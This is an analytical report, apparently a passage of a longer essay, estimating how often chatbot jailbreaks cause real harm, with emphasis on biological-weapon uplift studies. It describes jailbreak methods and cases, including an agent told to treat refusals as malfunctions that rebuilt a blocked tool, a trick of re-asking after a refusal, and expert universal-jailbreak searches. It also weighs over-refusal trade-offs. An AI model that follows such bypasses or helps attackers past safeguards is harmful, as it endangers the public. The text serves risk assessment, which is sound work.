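Their own study of self-harm conversations shows how much smaller a count of reported incidents can be than the underlying problem. Using OpenAI's figures, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million conversations with Americans about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and in 4 million in 2025. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's numbers to every company's chatbot. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Most bad answers don't lead to a death, so the gap doesn't mean that millions of deaths went unreported.

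But both OpenAI and its critics can cite it. The number of conversations in which people raised the subject tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, while the share that went wrong fell from 60% to a third. Chatbots therefore became safer per conversation, but the number of bad conversations still grew by two thirds.

### The DeepMind study of misuse

The best direct evidence on how much reported misuse involves jailbreaks is *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google. They collected 191 media-reported cases from January 2023 to March 2024, covering all companies' models. They separated people who had used a model's existing abilities, for example to clone a politician's voice, from people who had attacked the model itself.

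Nearly nine in ten cases involved no attack on a model. Of the 30 uses of a technical attack that the researchers recorded, 28 were research demonstrations, including all four jailbreaks. The other two were hardly crimes. In one, artists altered their pictures to spoil the training of models that copied their work without permission. In the other, a company offered an uncensored chatbot.

The press reported at least one harmful jailbreak during the study's 14 months, the one behind the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024. The study's result implies there were none anywhere in the world, so it either missed the most famous bypass of the period or recorded it as intimate imagery and not also as a jailbreak. Reporters usually describe the picture and the victim but seldom the prompt, so a study based on press articles will tend to undercount jailbreaks even when it includes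 the right cases. Marchal and colleagues themselves warn that attacks on models may happen without publicity.

The finding that most misuse needs no special skill is better supported, because OpenAI's ban reports and the police cases also suggest it. But the data behind it end in March 2024, before AI agents could carry out much of a cyberattack, so they can't show how much a jailbreak would help a hacker now.

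### From known cases to likely ones

If outsiders detect a share *d* of all cases and know of *k*, a simple estimate of the true number is:

$$N \approx \frac{k}{d}$$

Suppose someone accepts three cases in which a jailbreak of ChatGPT caused serious harm. If outsiders detect one case in ten, there were about 30 in total. Chance alone makes this estimate very uncertain. Three known cases are compatible with an expected number of known cases anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the total between about 6 and 88. The detection rate, *d*, adds more uncertainty because nobody has measured it.

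The share of cases that become known also varies with the kind of harm. A school shooting almost always makes the news, though the attacker's chats may not. A fraud victim who lost $2,000 may tell nobody. A detection rate that suits small frauds would therefore be wrong for massacres.

Even a poor record can rule out some claims, because so many people use ChatGPT. Suppose that 100,000 people a year jailbreak it for a dangerous purpose and that one in 1,000 of them causes serious harm. That makes 400 cases over four years, and if outsiders detected only one in twenty, they would know of about 20. Even a generous count of the cases described so far falls well short of that. So either far fewer people try, or far fewer of them succeed, or detection is worse than one in twenty. The strongest part of the optimistic reading is that jailbreaks would have been very hard to hide if they routinely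 led to disaster.

### What four quiet years can rule out

The same reasoning fails for rare disasters, such as an attack that kills hundreds of people. No known jailbreak of ChatGPT has led to one, so dividing the number of known cases (*k*) by the fraction detected (*d*) gives zero however poor detection is, which is too reassuring.

A better approach is to ask how high the rate could have been without anyone seeing a disaster. If disasters happen independently at a constant rate of *λ* a year, and outsiders detect a share *d* of them, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e*<sup>−*dλT*</sup>. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

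$$e^{-d\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{dT} \approx \frac{3}{dT}$$

ChatGPT has been public for four years, so with perfect detection the upper limit is 3/4 of a disaster a year, or one every 16 months. If outsiders would recognize ChatGPT's part in only half of such disasters, the limit doubles to 1.5 a year. The clean record doesn't rule out a rate that high, though nobody seriously believes it. Even with perfect detection, it would take 30 clean years to lower the limit to one disaster a decade.

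The table gives the chance of four clean years, with perfect detection, at different true rates.

| True rate of disasters | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| One a year | 2% |
| One every two years | 14% |
| One a decade | 67% |
| One a century | 96% |

Four years without a disaster that might kill thousands is only weak evidence about how often such disasters happen. Someone who began by thinking that one a decade and one a century were equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 41% and the second about 59%. With so many lives at risk, the difference between those two rates matters a great deal.

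The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is its hardest assumption to defend. If the rate has instead doubled every year as models improved, the lack of cases in the early years is weak evidence about later ones. The four years' rates then add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 times the first year's rate, so the limit for the first year is 3/15, or 0.2. The limit is 1.6 for the fourth year and 3.2 for the coming year, more than four times the figure for a constant rate.

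Under the most extreme assumption, that only experience with the current generation of models counts, the limit based on the three months since GPT-6 Astra's release is 12 a year, which is not reassuring.

People who expect disasters to stay rare therefore need other evidence, and the history of biological attacks provides some. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that successful attacks were exceedingly rare long before ChatGPT because few people have both the motive and the skill. But better models could give more people the skill.

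### Prevented or moved?

If ChatGPT's safeguards held and attackers used something else, the list of ChatGPT cases would stay short while the harm continued. Attackers can find facts with a search engine. They can get code and images from an open-weight model or another company's product, as two hacking cases from 2026 show.

*Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how an AI agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecom provider and 13 organizations that used its data center. The security company Malbear Labs named the campaign Operation Snowball. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model, with a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters that included an instruction to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts. The human operator chose the target and a few machines to avoid, then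 mostly typed things like "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

The agent reported reaching subscribers' billing records and millions of patient records. Malbear's post doesn't say whether the company checked these claims with any victim, so the harm is less certain than the attack. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence up to December 2025, described humans as still closely involved in AI-assisted attacks, and that description was out of date within a year.

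The other case involves Claude. In July, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on Trim, a Russian-speaking criminal who posted six ways around Claude's safeguards on a forum. In one of them, the user deletes a conversation after a refusal, opens a new one, blames the interruption on a bad connection and asks again more gently. Trim claimed this worked 90% of the time. Less than three months later, Trim was advertising a tool that combined jailbroken Claude with GLM-5 to scan websites for weaknesses. The tool was built with a Claude access key that cost $4. Mascellino mentions no victims.

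Trim, an experienced criminal, advised others to switch to Kimi, GLM-5 or MiniMax, all Chinese models, when Claude kept refusing. This is about as direct as evidence of displacement gets, but it concerns Claude's refusals, not ChatGPT's. Nothing in Malbear's findings suggests that the Snowball operator tried ChatGPT, and price or habit could explain the choice of DeepSeek just as well. Neither case shows that ChatGPT's safeguards led anyone to use another model instead.

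Safeguards can reduce harm even if most attackers switch to another model. Suppose 50 of 100 would-be attackers would succeed with a jailbroken ChatGPT. If its safeguards hold, 40 of the 100 give up and the other 60 switch to a weaker model, with which 30% succeed. That leaves 18 successful attacks instead of 50. If nobody gave up and the other model were just as good, the safeguards would prevent nothing. Skilled hackers are probably close to this case, while bored teenagers, impulsive people and beginners like the Japanese man who made ransomware in 2023 are more likely to give up. The blog Educated Guesswork takes a similar view, calling guardrails modestly effective on hosted models but impractical for stopping sophisticated users, who can turn to open ones.

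How much weaker the substitute is depends on timing. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say publicly available capabilities trail the best models by a few months at most. They conclude that restricting models gains little time, and that governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They also concede that the transition won't be smooth by default, and name schools, hospitals and power grids as badly defended.

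Operation Snowball supports both halves of their argument. The agent got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, then used others that dated from 2020 and 2013. According to the agent's own reports, the patient records were in a database that still had its default password. Ordinary maintenance would have stopped much of this, whichever model the attacker used. But those organizations had up to 13 years to fix the flaws and didn't, so a few months' delay before attackers get the next model helps only defenders who use the time to secure their systems.

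Displacement also makes the remaining harm harder to count, because no company has logs from a model that runs on an attacker's own computer. Malbear learned of Operation Snowball only because the attacker left a working folder open to anyone on the internet.

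## How does growing biological capability change what a bypass can do?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly tied a biological attack, or a serious attempt at one, to a jailbroken OpenAI model. The closest case is a plot in India whose main suspect consulted ChatGPT, apparently without getting around any safeguard. But a jailbreak gives its user access to whatever the model can do, and models have become much better at biology since 2023. A jailbreak could now do far more damage even if it works no more often than it did then.

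Police in Gujarat arrested Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, a doctor from Hyderabad, in November 2025 and accused him of trying to make ricin, a poison found in castor beans. A lead investigator said Mohiuddin had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. (The article dates the arrest to August, but Indian reports say November.) OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already online.

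ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) reports that the doctor had begun making the poison, but that police didn't yet know how pure it was or what he meant to attack. In May 2026 investigators charged him and two other men. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports that handlers abroad with links to Islamic State guided all three, and doesn't mention ChatGPT. He could have drawn on his medical training, a search engine and the handlers without using ChatGPT.

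In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most had asked about poisons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Journal's finding that experts who later read the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI employees said even a high school biology student could have followed some of the guides. OpenAI banned the users but didn't alert the authorities, though it says it does when it sees a credible danger.

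Neither Pearl nor The Decoder reports that these users needed a jailbreak, or that any of them made anything. If ChatGPT simply answered, its safeguards failed without a bypass, as they may have in the Florida State case. Some of the hundreds of users were presumably curious or writing fiction.

Terrorists use chatbots. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, has counted at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* also describes militants teaching one another to jailbreak chatbots, and interviews in which members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, said they used chatbots "a lot". Elgan (2026), in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, writes that people have already tried to develop biological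 weapons with chatbots, and cites an Anthropic report on the misuse of Claude. Some people therefore have the motive and some skill at jailbreaking, so it matters how much a successful jailbreak would help them.

### What OpenAI means by "High"

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide how much protection a model needs. Under the version adopted in April 2025, a model is "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is someone with a basic technical background in the subject, so a biology student would qualify but most people wouldn't. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole process without a human. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development if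 the model is Critical.

The rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, so it is also a rough guide to what a user could get from the model after a complete bypass.

The framework compares the model's help with the tools people had in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while the four-part test compares it with what else a particular attacker could have used at the time. A 2026 model might therefore deserve a High rating even if a jailbreak of it adds very little because the attacker could have downloaded an open-weight model that was nearly as good. But a fixed baseline lets OpenAI see the total increase in capability, which could become enormous even if each model looked only slightly more capable than the last.

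### From GPT-4 to ChatGPT Agent

In January 2024, evidence from OpenAI suggested that a bypass would give people very little extra help in creating a biological threat. The company had recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. OpenAI asked them all to work through the stages of creating a biological threat on paper. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that didn't refuse requests, so they had roughly what a perfect jailbreak would have given them.

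GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each subgroup, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI also corrected for comparing several outcomes at once, which made significance harder to reach.

In 2023, however, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. It gave accurate instructions, according to The Star, and a colleague took a box of the unassembled pieces to a meeting at the White House. The demonstration showed that ChatGPT contained dangerous knowledge. Because Esvelt is an expert who could tell a right answer from a wrong one, it did not show that a beginner could have obtained and used that knowledge.

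Fortune (2025) reported in June that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors to o3, then the company's best reasoning model, to reach the High level. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks with a user's own files. The company treated it as High in biology, but said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

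*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit focused on weapons of mass destruction, identifies two ways someone could misuse ChatGPT Agent. It could teach beginners to make or use dangerous materials, or help experts do so more easily. The High threshold and most of the experiments concern beginners.

The rating is partly a judgment call. The Decoder, again citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered its rating that autumn, though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Yet in February 2026 OpenAI said publicly that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in biology, like its other recent models. Either the lower rating was temporary or it concerned something other than the public label.

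### What written tests found

The best-known measure of models' ability in practical virology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers led by the nonprofit SecureBio published in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover laboratory problems that virologists usually learn to solve from colleagues, such as working out why an experiment went wrong. The person or model taking the test must pick out every true statement from a list, so guessing is much less useful than on most multiple-choice tests, which have one right answer per question.

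Expert virologists who could search the internet averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. The comparison matters more than how low both scores look, because an attacker without a virologist to consult might settle for a model that does better than most virologists.

A model's own score doesn't measure how much it helps a person, who may ask the wrong question or misunderstand the answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the problems to people. ("In silico" means done on a computer, and "dual-use" describes knowledge that can serve good or bad ends.) The study, mostly by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten from fields such as English and philosophy answered written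 questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with ordinary web searches. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each, with or without AI.

Participants using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices using AI beat experts using only the internet.

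That comparison is a bit unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ratios can also make a gain sound larger than it is, since a rise from 5% to 21% is about fourfold but still leaves about four in five answers wrong. Only ten people did the written tests, so one or two who were unusually good at using chatbots could have noticeably changed the results.

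Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were losing some of the available help by asking poor questions or overruling good answers. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use the models better, even if the models don't improve. In the same study, 89.6% of participants said they'd had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards, though much of what they needed was presumably ordinary biology that a sensible company wouldn't block.

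Anthropic found a smaller effect in its own test. In May 2025 it reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet on a written planning task about acquiring a biological weapon. This was one reason it gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants.

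### Novices in a real laboratory

All these people were writing answers, but making a virus also takes laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested whether models help novices with that work. Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

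Participants had five tasks: handling small amounts of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together these resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organizers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. Nobody was allowed to help them, and the assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

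The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial is better evidence of what a bypass could release than a test of the public chatbots would have been.

| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

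The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so and five without it, which is no real difference. The group with AI did better at growing cells, but the gain narrowly missed statistical significance across all participants (P = 0.059) and reached it only among those who attended regularly (P = 0.025). Participants with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

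So few people finished that the trial could have settled the main question only if the effect had been huge. By a standard calculation, a reliable test of whether AI doubles a 6.6% success rate would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. To get around this, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could slightly lower the chance of success, but it probably raises it modestly and is unlikely to triple it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

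Partial progress looks more favorable to AI. The team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with AI completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases. That would matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks.

Five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks with only the internet for guidance. They had an excellent laboratory, a harmless virus and no need to hide, none of which a terrorist could count on. Still, the barrier for beginners was already lower than people suggest when they say such work takes years of practice, at least for a virus as convenient as this one.

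### Why the results differ

Hong and colleagues found that the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but poor ones for assembling DNA, often recommending the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to order the right ones. Unlike a written test, where each question comes with all the information needed to answer it, the laboratory work required novices to notice that something had gone wrong, work out what to ask and recognize a bad answer.

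Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People probably learn some of these tasks better by watching someone do them than by reading even a perfect explanation. Researchers call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, meaning what people can do but can't easily put into words.

A large percentage-point gain on a written test can also shrink to a small one in the chance of finishing a long project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five steps that depend on knowledge and five that depend on manual skill. A novice has a 60% chance of getting through each knowledge step and a 50% chance of getting through each manual one. AI raises the 60% to 90% but doesn't change the 50%. The chance of passing all five knowledge steps rises from about 8% to 59%, which would be a very large gain on a written test. The chance of finishing the project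 rises more than sevenfold, but only from 0.2% to 1.8%. In a trial with 77 people in each group, that would mean one or two successes against none, a difference the researchers could easily have attributed to luck.

How well tacit knowledge protects people is disputed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organization RAND, argue that safety assessments rely on it too heavily and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a patient amateur can learn difficult practical skills alone. But virology requires different skills from chemistry, and one amateur's success is little evidence of how many others failed.

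Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a fine Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. He was more worried about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert quoted in the same investigation, said that even experts often struggle to turn a virus into a weapon, and that chatbots' logistical advice could help them refine a plan. Active Site's trial did not test whether chatbots help experts, because it included none.

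Trained people may also have less need for a jailbreak. A biologist can split a project into questions that any colleague might ask, much as the malware developer asked ChatGPT for harmless-looking components. The safeguards are therefore weakest against the people most able to use the answers. However, there are far fewer of these people than novices, and very few of them want to kill anyone.

Active Site's trial used models from mid-2025, and several newer generations have been released since. Better models should make fewer mistakes with sequences and materials, but higher scores on written tests won't show whether they can also replace hands-on practice in the lab.

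### An unchanged bypass rate can grow more dangerous

A simple formula brings these things together:

$$\text{expected extra harm} = N \times b \times (p_1 - p_0) \times S$$

*N* is the number of people each year who try to get a model's help with a biological attack by bypassing its safeguards, and *b* is the chance that an attempt produces correct help. *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that a person with that help carries out an attack, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the same person's chance without it, and *S* is the average number of deaths in an attack. The difference *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub> is the uplift. If the jailbreak makes the model less accurate, *b* is lower.

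Nobody knows the true values, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose 200 people try each year, one try in 20 works (*b* = 5%), *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.01%, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average. The table below varies only *p*<sub>1</sub>. In the top row, success is 1.4 times as likely, which is close to the estimate from Active Site's trial.

| Chance of success with help (*p*<sub>1</sub>) | Extra attacks | Expected extra deaths a year |
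|---|---|---|
| 0.014% | One in 2,500 years | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | One in about 110 years | 9 |
| 1% | One in about 10 years | 99 |

Ten people a year get past the safeguards in every row, but the expected harm is almost 250 times as large in the last row as in the first. Tracking only the success rate of jailbreaks would miss this increase. To bring the expected harm back to 0.4 deaths a year, OpenAI would have to cut the share of successful tries from one in 20 to about one in 5,000. Making a model twice as hard to jailbreak but ten times as useful to an attacker increases the expected harm. Four years without an attack would be unsurprising in any of these rows, as the earlier calculation about rare disasters showed.

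The formula treats its parts as independent, and they probably aren't. More people may try once they hear that models are good at this. The most capable attackers may also be the best at jailbreaking and the most likely to choose something that spreads, and then multiplying averages gives too low an estimate. *S* is especially uncertain. According to The Star, there have been a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, all fairly small, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. A contagious disease could kill millions, so the average depends mostly on how likely the worst case is, which we know least about.

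Open-weight models raise *p*<sub>0</sub>. As they catch up with ChatGPT in biology, *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub> shrinks towards zero, but the world is no safer, because an attack is as likely as before. Pearl suggests that an uncensored copy of a frightening 2026 model might be about two years away, for people who know where to look. On that view, ChatGPT's safeguards delay access to the knowledge but can't prevent it.

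### Have the safeguards kept pace?

OpenAI has more safeguards for biology than for almost any other subject. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* lists controls on who can access the company's systems, in addition to the usual refusals, monitoring and bans.

Several imperfect layers of safeguards can be strong together. If each of three layers lets through one dangerous request in ten and they fail independently, one in 1,000 gets past all three. But a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past a classifier that checks the same words, so the real rate is probably higher. Account bans help because they depend on a person's behavior over time, not on a single prompt.

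The British AI Security Institute has some of the best evidence of progress in safeguards. In December 2025 it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model. On the newer one they took more than seven hours, which is about 40 times as long but still roughly one working day.

We can't convert seven hours of an expert's time directly into a value for *b*. A novice might try for a month and fail, and every failed attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice and ban the account. So novices, who would gain most from the help, are among the least able to get it unless someone else shares or sells them a jailbreak. A state or a well-organized group could easily devote seven hours of an expert's time to finding one.

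OpenAI pays outsiders to look for such methods. After releasing ChatGPT Agent, it offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer all ten test questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several different jailbreaks. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. This is sensible when a jailbreak could be used to get weapons advice, but it means outsiders must rely on OpenAI to report the results.

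Journalists have run cruder tests, with results that varied widely between models. In October 2025, NBC News used a publicly known jailbreak to ask several OpenAI models about explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. GPT-5, the flagship at the time, refused in all 20 tests. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that ChatGPT switched to when users reached their usage limit, complied 49% of the time, and the older o4-mini complied 93% of the time. OpenAI's two open-weight models complied with 243 of 250 requests.

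An attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to trick, so strong safeguards on the flagship don't protect the rest. The smaller model is easier to trick, which means a higher *b* in the formula, but it also knows less, which probably means a lower *p*<sub>1</sub>. NBC's tests measured only whether the models answered, and earlier work on jailbreaks gives good reason to doubt that every answer was correct.

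The New York Times also tried a standard jailbreak, and ChatGPT discussed details of the lethal virus featured in Esvelt's White House demonstration. In another exchange, ChatGPT refused to help Esvelt with a calculation, saying the result would be too easy to repurpose for harm, but then did the calculation with a harmless substance. OpenAI said that this second example wouldn't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, and that it regularly checks for jailbreaks.

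Seven experts in virology and biosecurity read chats that the Times had collected from several companies' models. One of them, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, found some of the strategies for spreading infection remarkably creative and realistic. Google and Anthropic, like OpenAI, denied that their models' chats gave enough detail to act on. Such disputes are hard to settle in public because nobody can responsibly print the chats or carry out the instructions. Experts can also fill in gaps from their own knowledge, so a transcript may look more useful to them than it would be to a beginner.

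Protections are weaker outside biology. In November 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. This fits the British institute's experience that safeguards for most categories of harm are far easier to bypass than those for biology.

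Stricter refusals would help in some cases, but they would also block some legitimate research. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The concern is reasonable, because many people study viruses to cure diseases, and much of their work looks alarming out of context. Anthropic, by contrast, told the Times that it accepts some needless refusals about biology. If there are a million honest researchers for each attacker, a rule that wrongly blocks 1% of them stops 10,000 researchers for every attacker it catches.

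Verifying users' identities could ease this conflict. Esvelt, who has advised both OpenAI and Anthropic, wants companies to block a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. OpenAI has moved partway toward this by offering vetted life scientists a version with fewer restrictions. A company that can serve real virologists separately has less reason to give anonymous users the benefit of the doubt. The vetting would also have to guard against stolen and shared accounts, because Storm-2139 reached OpenAI's models with legitimate customers' keys.

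The same formula applies to hacking, but with fewer obstacles between the answer and the harm. A model can attack a computer by itself, get the result immediately and try again thousands of times, whereas the novices in Active Site's laboratory had to wait days to learn whether their cells had survived. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test with their refusals turned down.
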